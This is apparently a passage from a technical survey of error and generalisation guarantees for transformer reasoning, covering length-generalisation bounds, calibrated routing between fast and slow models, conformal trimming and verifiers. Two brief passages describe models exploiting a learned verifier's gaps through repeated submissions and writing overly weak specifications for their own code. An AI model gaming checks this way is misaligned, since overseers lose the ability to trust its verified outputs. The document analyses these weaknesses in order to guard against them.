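Zhao and colleagues bound the test loss by the training loss plus a multiple of the total variation distance between training and test problems. This is only an upper limit, so it can't explain the failure. For an entirely new combination, the distance is 100% and the limit exceeds the largest possible loss. The formula also has no term for the number of rules the network could have learned, so it is valid only for a model fixed before the data was drawn.

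With more varied training, small networks do handle new combinations. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, used six functions, each a random table that replaces every letter of the alphabet with another. They trained small networks on 80% of the possible sequences of functions and tested them on the rest. Networks scored zero when they gave only the final answer, but were almost perfect when they wrote out the intermediate strings, even on sequences of two functions, where training covered about 29 of the 36 pairs.

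The step-by-step networks did worse when Pruthi and colleagues made some functions common in certain positions during training but rare in those positions during the test. Changing which functions followed each other did little harm to networks trained on the random tables, except in extreme cases where some pairs were missing, such as the three-combination experiment.

Pruthi and colleagues also explain why networks that answer directly sometimes seem to combine functions. Different sequences of ordinary operations, such as sorting a string or finding its most common letter, often compute the same overall function. A network can then answer a new sequence by using the overall function it learned from an old one. Accuracy was 70% when every test sequence shared its overall function with a training sequence, and 4% when none did. A good score on new combinations is therefore weak evidence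 that a model has combined functions, unless the combinations also produce new overall functions.

### A table of steps is enough

The six functions are random, so they have no underlying rule to learn. Each is a table with 26 entries, so all six together have 156. There are 46,656 sequences of six functions and about 309 million strings of six letters, giving roughly 14 trillion questions. A system that has memorised the 156 entries and looks them up in the requested order answers all of these questions correctly. Its step error rates are zero, so the first-mistake bound guarantees that every chain is correct.

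The bounds require that the model gets the steps right and that its training or testing has covered the states from which it will take them. A model can meet these conditions by recalling the steps or by computing them, so the bounds can be applied without settling which it does. A model that has only memorised whole solutions usually fails the conditions, because the number of possible combinations of steps soon exceeds any possible training set.

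A memorised table is enough here because the question specifies which function to apply next. The procedure for column addition also determines the next step. In a mathematical proof, the model has to choose the next step, and that choice can depend on everything written so far. Two proofs rarely pass through the same state, and these bounds count only one proof as correct, as do the bounds for full chains. Measuring error rates for a new kind of proof would also require correct partial proofs of that kind. The bounds are therefore most useful for long calculations that follow a known procedure, and almost useless for an open problem whose solution depends on a connection nobody has made before.

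## Bounds for problems longer than those in training

Column addition works for numbers of any length, but a store of solved sums covers only the sums in it. Researchers therefore test whether models trained on short problems can solve longer ones. Success, called length generalisation, is good evidence that a model has learned a procedure and not just solutions or habits tied to length.

### Rules that fit every short example

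Suppose a model reads a row of random letters and must say whether all 26 letters of the alphabet have appeared. A rule that always answers "no" is right for every row of up to 25 letters, and a million more rows that short wouldn't expose it. For every task and training length, some rule follows the correct procedure up to that length and does something else beyond it. The networks that Zhao and colleagues trained on four-letter strings behaved much like such a rule.

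A guarantee therefore requires a limit on how complicated the learned rule can be. It also requires a proof that any two rules within that limit either agree everywhere or differ on some input below a certain length. A learner that is right on every input up to that length is then right on all longer ones.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that for many tasks there is a training length that is enough for an idealised learner to generalise to longer inputs, but they did not show what that length is. The learner sees the correct output for every input up to some length. From the transformers that reproduce all these outputs, it picks one that is close to the simplest. If one algorithm of a suitable kind solves the task at every length, then once the training inputs are long enough, the learner's choice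 is also right at twice the training length. Only finitely many algorithms are as simple as the right one, and each wrong one fails at some length, so sufficiently long training inputs rule out all the wrong ones.

Many suitable algorithms can be written in C-RASP, a small language whose programs count the symbols read so far and compare the counts. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether a string has more a's than b's. In experiments, the theory correctly predicted which tasks small transformers could still do on longer inputs.

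*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gave the first figures for how long training inputs must be for idealised transformers with one or two layers to generalise to longer inputs. It shows that a short input can get nearly the same answer as a long one. For example, if a network's answer depends only on the proportions of 0s and 1s, a string of a million symbols with 60% ones gets the same answer as a string of five symbols with three ones. Two networks that agree on the short strings must therefore nearly agree on the long ones.

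For one layer and a permitted error of ε, their bound is proportional to the larger of two quantities. The first grows as 1/ε² and as the sixth power of the vocabulary size, so doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by 64. The second is 2^(p/γ), where p is the number of bits of precision and γ is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and a lower one. With 16 bits and a gap of 0.5, the second quantity is about 4.3 billion. Experiments by Izzo and colleagues suggest that much shorter inputs can be enough.

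### Why no formula covers every transformer

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can compute such a length for transformers in general, even those with only two layers. Their proof relies on a result, completed by Yuri Matiyasevich in 1970, that no algorithm can decide for every equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers.

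1. A C-RASP program can check a multiplication. With the help of some marker symbols, it accepts a row of x's only if the blocks after it each contain one y and as many z's as there are x's. Three x's and two blocks therefore come with six z's, because 3 × 2 = 6.
2. By combining such checks, a program can accept only strings that spell out a solution to a given equation. If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string.
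3. Suppose someone could calculate, from the size of two programs, a length by which they must differ if they differ at all. They could then compare the program for any equation with one that rejects everything, on all strings up to that length, and find out whether the equation has a solution. Since no algorithm can do this, nobody can calculate such a length.

Even a short equation can require very long strings. The smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 with y > 0 has x = 1,766,319,049. A program that accepts only strings writing out this solution in unary, including x², rejects every string with fewer than 3 × 10¹⁸ symbols, so no shorter training example could distinguish it from a program that always rejects.

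The theorem applies to transformers that don't round the numbers inside attention. Yang and colleagues suggest that it helps explain why transformers in experiments generalise only partially to longer inputs, for example from 50 symbols to 150. But the theorem concerns the worst case, and the tasks in such experiments are usually far simpler than solving equations, so it does little to explain a particular failure.

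Rounding inside attention makes a bound possible. Yang and colleagues proved that the required length of training inputs then grows at most exponentially with the size of the network, and that some tasks need inputs that long. This leaves a vast number of possible training strings, but *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the learner needs only those with a short description, such as "a, 1,000 times, then b".

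They use this result to explain why, in experiments, transformers fail on longer strings in a task they should be able to learn according to the C-RASP theory. The task is to recognise strings with an even number of a's, up to a maximum of 50. The new upper limit on the number of examples needed grows exponentially with that maximum. The limit grows much more slowly for checking only that a string has more than 50 a's, and networks did much better on that task. The explanation is plausible, but an upper limit can't show that the harder task needs so many examples.

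### A length beyond which nothing new appears

In October, *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) combined the number of training examples and their length in one bound. The paper covers fixed-precision transformers, which round after each operation so that every parameter and intermediate result belongs to a finite set of numbers. In the basic version, the network also gets no direct information about a symbol's position.

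A transformer stores a list of numbers for each symbol it reads, which it can use when processing later symbols. Rounding allows only finitely many different lists, and the transformer never deletes one. Henry and colleagues can therefore describe the network as an automaton, a machine that moves between a finite number of states as it reads. It may stay in one state for any number of symbols, but it can't return to a state it has left. In the alphabet task, the state is the set of letters seen so far, which can change at most 26 times.

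Another automaton of this kind compares two networks, a student that has learned from examples and a teacher that computes the true rule. When their outputs first differ, the automaton enters a disagreement state and stays there. The threshold length C is an upper limit on how many times this automaton can change state.

Suppose the student and teacher disagree on an input of a million symbols. If we delete every symbol that did not change the automaton's state, at most C symbols remain. They take the automaton through the same states, so the two networks still disagree. Therefore, if the networks agree on every input of up to C symbols, they agree on inputs of any length.

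### Fewer but longer examples

In practice, a learner sees only a sample. Suppose it gets N training strings, drawn at random from all strings of up to K symbols, and fits them perfectly. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on random strings up to any greater length is at most

error ≤ ρ · B / (N · a_C(K))

Here B depends on the size of the networks, the precision and δ. If there are s different symbols, ρ = s/(s − 1), and a_C(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K independent tries that each succeed with probability 1/s. The bound follows from three observations.

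1. In any state that the automaton can leave, at least one of the s symbols makes it leave. A random symbol therefore moves it on with probability at least 1/s.
2. The automaton changes state at most C times. Of the long strings that lead to disagreement, at least a share a_C(K) therefore do so within their first K symbols.
3. An ordinary generalisation bound limits the disagreement on strings from the training source to B/N. Dividing by a_C(K) gives a limit for longer strings, and ρ allows for training strings shorter than K.

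With two symbols and C = 20, all 20 tries have to succeed at K = 20, so a_C(K) is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. At K = 40, it is 56.3%. Doubling the training length therefore cuts the number of examples needed for the same guarantee by a factor of about 590,000. Increasing the length from 20 to 21 cuts it by a factor of 11. The table assumes that 1,000 examples would be enough if a_C(K) were 100%.

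| Training length (K) | a_C(K) | Examples needed | Total symbols, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1.05 billion | 21 billion |
| 25 | 0.2% | 491,000 | 12 million |
| 30 | 4.9% | 20,300 | 610,000 |
| 40 | 56.3% | 1,780 | 71,000 |
| 60 | 99.7% | 1,003 | 60,000 |

The total number of symbols is lowest at a length of around 50. Beyond that, longer strings add symbols but little information. Below a length of 20, the theorem gives no guarantee, however many examples there are. Henry and colleagues also construct tasks where the average error on long strings is at least a constant divided by N · a_C(K), so this trade-off between sample size and length is unavoidable in general.

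The researchers tested the predictions with ordinary training on three kinds of task, including the alphabet task with 10 to 20 letters. When tested on strings five times longer than those in training, networks often needed far fewer training symbols to reach the same accuracy if the training strings were longer. More complex tasks needed both more examples and longer ones. The size of the student mattered less than the bound suggests. The results don't show how often training succeeds, because they kept only the runs in which a network fitted all its training examples.

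### How far the threshold is from real models

GPT-2 small has 12 layers and a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. For a network of that size, the formulas for C give more than 10⁴⁷ tokens, even with their constant set to only 1, while GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens at once. The true number of state changes may be much smaller than C, but Henry and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet give realistic figures for particular models.

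Deployed models also use information about the position of each token. An extension of the theorem covers attention heads that see only the last few tokens, but it weakens the guarantee. With two symbols, two layers and a window of four tokens, the guaranteed chance that a random symbol advances the automaton falls from 1/2 to 1/512. The theorem is harder to extend to RoPE, a common way to encode position. Real transformers can also generalise to longer inputs on some tasks that fixed-precision transformers can't perform at every length, such as checking whether a string has more a's than b's.

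The theorem also assumes an idealised learner. One version of this learner draws parameter settings at random until it finds one that fits every training example, which would be infeasible for a real network. The theorem is therefore more useful as a reason to include long enough training examples than as a way to certify a model.

### Chains of thought that grow with the problem

Longer problems often need longer chains of thought. A transformer that writes out its steps can in principle track five cups through any number of rearrangements. This problem probably lies outside TC⁰, the class of problems to which transformers are limited without written steps. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on short lists of rearrangements may not teach a transformer to track the cups through lists of any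 length. The guarantees based on C-RASP cover only problems in TC⁰ when the model has a fixed vocabulary and encodes position in the usual ways, even if it writes out its steps.

One obstacle is finding the right place in a long text, and another is finding the latest of several entries about the same thing. Kraus and colleagues address the first by giving every position its own label, and the second by recording changes instead of values. Suppose a lamp is off at the start, and the chain records each "off to on" and each "on to off". The lamp is on if there is one more "off to on" than "on to off", so the model can count entries instead of looking for the latest. With an unlimited supply of labels, the guarantee extends to anything a computer can calculate.

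In the experiments, small networks were trained on problems of length up to 30 and tested on problems of length up to 60. With labels, networks that tracked five objects could handle problems about 1.7 times as long as those in training, and recording changes improved this further. These figures come from the best three training runs, chosen partly for their success on longer problems, so a typical run may do worse.

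Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, proved a result about a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent on problems with one and two steps. The transformer follows a list of instructions and writes down the new state after each one.

How far the network can go beyond two steps depends on the instructions. If each instruction turns a dial, exactly one turn leads from any position to any other, and the network learns to attend almost entirely to the right instruction. It then solves problems of up to about d^c steps, where d is the size of the vocabulary and c is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is about 220 steps if c is 0.5 and about three if c is 0.1.

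Five cups can be rearranged in 120 ways, 24 of which move a ball from the second cup to the fourth. The network can therefore attend to the wrong instruction in training and still give the right answer, so training can end before its attention is precise. Longer lists contain more wrong instructions that can draw attention away from the right one, and the proof guarantees success only up to twice the training length.

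Repeated self-training gets around this limit. In each round, the network solves problems twice as long as before, then trains on its own answers. Nine rounds take it from two steps to 1,024. The number of variable names eventually limits the length of the problems, because each step needs a new name. These names are much like the labels that Kraus and colleagues use.

This proof covers the training process, which the other guarantees leave out. But the researchers made the network simple enough to analyse by fixing most of its attention parameters at zero and training its two parts separately. The theorem also holds only as the vocabulary grows without limit, so it gives no figure for any particular language model.

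### When written proofs help with longer problems

In *Boule or Baguette?* (February 2026), Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan tested pretrained language models on problems longer than those in training. They generated more than 23 million true and false statements in propositional logic, with proofs in Lean. Some models learned to write a proof before answering "true" or "false", while others learned to answer directly. The researchers trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

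The title refers to the shapes of the problem families. A broad, shallow family, like a round loaf, has many different statements with fairly short proofs, while a narrow, deep one has few kinds of statement but long proofs. Writing proofs generally helped models on the broad families and hurt them on the narrow ones. The largest gap was on a version of the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two pigeons. Models with 7 billion parameters did up to 50 percentage points better on these problems when they answered directly instead of writing a proof.

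The models that wrote proofs made fewer ordinary mistakes, but on deep problems they often failed to finish. Tong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a one-layer transformer that had to decide whether one symbol leads to another along one of several separate chains. With more chains, the transformer became less accurate on distances longer than those in training when it answered directly, but not when it wrote out steps first. But to handle chains four times as long, it had to be about 16 times as wide if it wrote steps, and only about four times as wide if it answered directly.

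The models that answered directly may have succeeded without learning a longer deduction. In one of the narrow families, the task amounts to checking whether a statement appears in a list, which may take a single comparison however long the formal proof is. The other models also sometimes gave correct answers without valid proofs.

The training proofs came from a fixed search program and included its dead ends, so the models had to imitate long searches even when a shorter argument existed. Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, which Tong and colleagues did not test, can develop their own methods and might avoid some of these failures.

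## Error guarantees measured on a finished model

Fresh test questions alone can support a guarantee, regardless of how developers trained the model, as in the 300-test calculation. Newer methods also use such questions to determine when a system should use a model's answer, which makes it possible to control the error rate as well as measure it.

### Choosing when to call a slower model

Reasoning models use a lot of compute because they write long chains of thought, even for easy questions. *PAC Reasoning* (2025) pairs a reasoning model with a faster one that answers directly. The fast model answers first, and the system calculates an uncertainty score between 0 and 1, for example from the probabilities the fast model assigned to its own tokens. If the score is below a threshold, the system returns the fast model's answer. Otherwise it calls the reasoning model.

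An added error is a question that the slow model gets right and the combined system gets wrong. The researchers aim to keep the rate of added errors at or below ε, with confidence 1 − α. They choose the threshold using held-out calibration questions.

1. Before seeing the calibration data, fix a list of thresholds in increasing order.
2. Run both models on the calibration questions and count the added errors that each threshold would cause.
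3. Turn each count into an upper confidence limit on the true rate.
4. Go up the list, stop at the first threshold whose limit exceeds ε, and use the one before it. If the first threshold fails, always call the slow model.

Suppose there are n = 2,000 calibration questions and both ε and α are 5%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives an upper limit equal to the measured rate plus a margin of √(ln(1/α)/(2n)). Here the margin is 2.7 percentage points. The counts below are invented.

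| Threshold | Questions left to the fast model | Added errors | Measured rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 600 | 4 | 0.2% | 2.9% |
| 0.4 | 1,100 | 16 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| 0.6 | 1,500 | 40 | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| 0.8 | 1,800 | 90 | 4.5% | 7.2% |

The system uses 0.6, and the fast model answers about three quarters of the questions. The measured rate at 0.8 is also below 5%, but relying on measured rates is risky. When the researchers relied on them, added errors averaged 3.5% on MATH-500, where the limit was 3%, and 9.6% on logic puzzles, where the limit was 8%.

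Trying many thresholds in this way doesn't require more tests, unlike choosing the best of 100 systems after seeing their results. The true rate of added errors never falls as the threshold rises, so the first unsafe threshold on the list doesn't depend on the calibration data. The procedure can end up with an unsafe threshold only if it accepts that one, which happens with probability at most α.

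The guarantee limits how much higher the combined system's error rate can be than the slow model's. If the slow model gets 10% of questions wrong, the combined system may get up to 15% wrong and still meet its 5% limit. For questions without a known answer, the researchers measure how far the two models' answers differ in meaning. This measure is less reliable for reasoning, because a solution with one wrong digit can be nearly identical in meaning to a correct one.

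In tests on MATH-500 with two small Qwen3 models and a 3% limit on added errors, added errors averaged 2.1%. The system called the slow model on 21% of questions and used 38% fewer tokens. These experiments relied on a bell-curve approximation that is accurate only for large samples. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the approximation, but with 300 calibration questions its margin is 7.1 points, which exceeds the 3% limit, so the system would always call the slow model. An exact calculation for right-or-wrong answers gives a smaller margin when errors are rare.

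### Groups of questions and single questions

The average error rate can be low even when the rate on one kind of question is high. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models*, found this with logic puzzles. Ordinary PAC reasoning kept added errors to 6.0% overall, within the 8% limit, but had a high error rate on the largest puzzles. Using a separate threshold for each group brought every group within the limit but reduced the token saving from 28% to 11%.

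Each group needs its own calibration questions, so separate limits require more data. If the 2,000 questions in the example above are split into ten equal groups, Hoeffding's margin rises from 2.7 to 8.7 points, and no threshold can meet a 5% limit. The confidence also applies to each group separately, so if each of the ten groups has exactly 95% confidence, the chance that all ten limits hold is only about 60%. Setting α to 0.5% for each group raises that chance to at least 95% but widens the margins by about a third.

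When questions have no group labels, Huang and colleagues group those with similar uncertainty scores. These groups may not match the ones users care about, such as medical questions about one disease.

Users would ideally have a guarantee for their own question. Zeng and Jing (2025), in *A note on conditional PAC-efficient reasoning in large language model routing*, prove that such a guarantee almost rules out using the fast model. For one fixed question, the fast answer is either good enough or not, and only the choice of calibration sample is random. If the fast answer isn't good enough, the system fails whenever it returns that answer. With α = 5%, the system must therefore call the slow model on that question for at least 95% of possible calibration samples.

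This is an obstacle because the calibration data look the same whether the fast model would get a new question right or wrong. Without further assumptions, the system cannot tell where the fast model will fail, so it has to treat nearly every new question as a possible failure.

### Updating the threshold during use

*Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the threshold as questions arrive and needs no calibration set. The system can detect a bad fast answer only by also calling the slow model, so it does this for a random share of the questions below the threshold. If the share is 10%, each error it finds counts as about ten, to account for errors in the answers it didn't check.

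The system tests whether each threshold is safe by betting. Each threshold starts with a capital of 1, and the system bets part of it on every question. The capital grows a little if no added error appears and shrinks much more if one does. If the threshold is unsafe, its capital can't grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The system uses the highest threshold whose capital, like that of every lower threshold, is at least 1/α. With ε = 8%, α = 10%, a 10% share of checks and bets close to the maximum, a threshold can pass after about 260 questions without a detected error.

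The guarantee holds at all times simultaneously, so operators can check the results as often as they like. But if the questions change, it covers only a weighted average over all questions so far. Suppose the current threshold would have caused an added error rate of 1% on 9,000 easy questions and 40% on the latest 1,000. With equal weights, the average is 4.9%, which is within a 5% limit even though the rate on the latest questions is far above it.

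Even this weaker guarantee needs a stricter rule. With 20 equally weighted thresholds and α = 10%, a threshold's capital must reach 200 instead of 10. Yu and colleagues recommend the easier rule in practice because it kept errors within the limit in their tests, but their theorem doesn't cover it when questions change. In one test where questions became harder over time, the updated threshold stayed within the 5% limit while a fixed threshold exceeded it.

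### Withholding answers and trimming claims

A system without a better model to call can withhold doubtful answers. *PAC Reasoning* describes a method that does this for language models that judge other models' answers. The method limits how often they disagree with people among the judgements they give. The error rate depends on whether withheld answers are counted. For example, if a system answers half of all questions and gets 5% of all questions wrong, 10% of the answers it gives are wrong.

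A system can also remove only the doubtful parts of an answer. Mohri and Hashimoto did this in 2024 with conformal prediction, a method that sets a cut-off by ranking calibration examples. They split each response into claims and give each a confidence score, such as how often it reappears when the model answers the question repeatedly. For each calibration response, they find the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim.

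With 99 calibration responses and a 90% target, the system uses the 90th smallest of their cut-offs. If the new question comes from the same source, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. There is therefore a 90% chance that the chosen cut-off is high enough to remove every false claim from the response. This 90% is an average over calibration samples. For a particular sample of 99, the true rate typically differs from it by about three percentage points.

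Removing claims one by one works for a biography but can leave a deduction without a step it needs. Suppose a model outputs three claims: James writes 6 pages each time, 12 pages a week and 624 pages a year. If the system removes the second claim, the third is still true but unsupported.

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, therefore require every remaining claim to follow from the question, accepted knowledge and the claims before it. GPT-4o draws a graph that links each claim to the claims it depends on. When the system removes a claim, it also removes everything that depends on it, so it would remove the 624 too. They then calibrate the cut-off on whole trimmed solutions.

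On competition problems, this method reached 90% correctness while keeping close to 80% of the claims. But removing claims can also remove the answer, and even an empty response would satisfy the guarantee. At this setting, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer.

When Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the trimmed solutions back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps, its error rate fell from 28% to about 11%. The guarantee doesn't cover the steps the model adds.

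*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the method assumes access to the true dependencies between claims, which may not be available. If people judge the trimmed calibration solutions directly, the 90% guarantee holds even with a poor graph, though the system may remove more than necessary. The objection matters more if people judge single claims and rely on the graph for the rest, which takes less work. GPT-4o also struggled to draw graphs for long solutions, where such a method would be most useful.

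### Learning to check a chain

A system that could check each solution would not need uncertainty scores. Proof checkers do this for formal proofs, but most reasoning is in ordinary language. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) ask how many examples it takes to learn a verifier, a rule that reports the first faulty step in a chain of reasoning.

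The simplest generalisation bound applies unchanged when the learner chooses from a finite set H of verifiers that includes a perfect one, and the training chains come from a fixed source and are each labelled with their first mistake. For infinite sets of verifiers, the number of labelled chains needed grows with the logarithm of chain length, as Joshi and colleagues found for learning to write chains.

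The guarantee fails once a model uses the verifier's feedback. If a verifier wrongly accepts 1% of faulty chains, a model that submits 100 independent faulty chains has a 63% chance of getting one accepted. Revising each rejected chain may raise that chance further, because the revised chains no longer come from the source that supplied the training examples.

Balcan and colleagues therefore define a "trustable" verifier, which on most problems rejects every faulty chain, whatever its source. To learn one, they assume that each training problem comes with all its accepted solutions and that there are only finitely many possible steps. At every point in each accepted solution, they create a negative example for each possible next step that departs from all the accepted solutions. Every faulty chain must contain such a step, so a verifier that rejects all these examples rejects every faulty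 chain for that problem.

The simplest bound for a finite class then applies again, with problems in place of chains. The verifier may still fail on up to a fraction ε of new problems, and a model that keeps trying could exploit those failures.

The assumptions are hard to meet. With 50 steps and 1,000 possible choices at each, a single solution produces about 50,000 negative examples. If a step can be any sentence, nobody could list all the negative examples. The verifier also rejects any valid argument that isn't among the accepted solutions.

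If problems have many correct solutions and the learner sees only one, chosen at random, the number of examples needed can grow with the number of candidate verifiers, |H|, instead of its logarithm. In this case, the learner accepts a chain only if every verifier that fits the data accepts it. It never accepts a faulty chain, but with 2^1000 candidate verifiers, the bound is too large for anyone to collect that many examples.

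### Models that prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train self-proving models, which prove their answers to a verifier. People write the verifier for one task, rather than training it, and prove that it is sound, meaning that it accepts any given wrong answer with probability at most s, whatever the model sends it. If the verifier accepts 98% of the model's answers and s is 1%, at least 97% of the answers are correct.

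Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. To prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, for example, the model can supply the equation 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. A verifier checks the equation and confirms that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides 3 × 30 − 84, so it can't be larger than 6. If the model answers 3, it can't supply such an equation, because adding or subtracting multiples of 84 and 30 always gives a multiple of 6.

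The model can learn by imitating successful exchanges with the verifier, or by reinforcement learning that rewards it when the verifier accepts. Amit and colleagues note that developers have since widely adopted the second approach. But many training programs compare the model's answer with a known one. New questions have no known answer, so such training can improve the model without giving users a way to check an individual answer.

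A sound verifier also needs an exact definition of a correct answer, just as a proof in Lean needs the right formal statement. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) warns that models which write their own specifications for code sometimes make them too weak.

### When the questions or the model change

The error guarantees for a calibrated threshold, a conformal cut-off and a learned verifier hold only if new questions come from the same source as the sample. If a tenth of the questions come from a new source, a 5% limit on added errors could rise to 14.5%, which is 5% of the familiar questions plus all of the new ones. A sound hand-written verifier doesn't have this weakness. If questions become harder, the model may prove fewer answers, but the verifier is no more likely to accept a false one.

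The average loss can stay within the set limit even when some test problems come from a new source. *PAC Reasoning* calibrated a threshold on 300 problems from MATH-500, then tested it on sets of 200 that included 20, 40 or 60 AIME problems. The loss stayed within the limit because the system called the slow model more often as the share of AIME problems grew. This depends on the fast model being less certain about the questions it gets wrong, so the system would still accept a confident mistake on an unfamiliar topic.

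Random checks can reveal a change that affects many questions. Suppose a system handles 10,000 questions a day and also sends a random 1% of them to the slow model. If added errors rise from 2% to 10%, the 100 daily checks will find about ten errors instead of two, and the operators can lower the threshold or recalibrate. They can't undo the mistakes the system made in the meantime. They also need people or a reliable program to judge some of the answers, because comparing the two models won't reveal mistakes that both make.

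A new version of either model requires a new calibration, even if the users stay the same, because the errors and the uncertainty scores may have changed. Operators can reuse the old questions only if they still resemble what users ask and the new model wasn't trained on them.

Monitoring works worst for rare kinds of question. A kind that makes up 1% of the traffic gets about one check a day in this example, so collecting 300 checks would take ten months. Finding no errors in those checks would put an upper bound of 1% on the error rate only if the questions and the model had stayed the same throughout.
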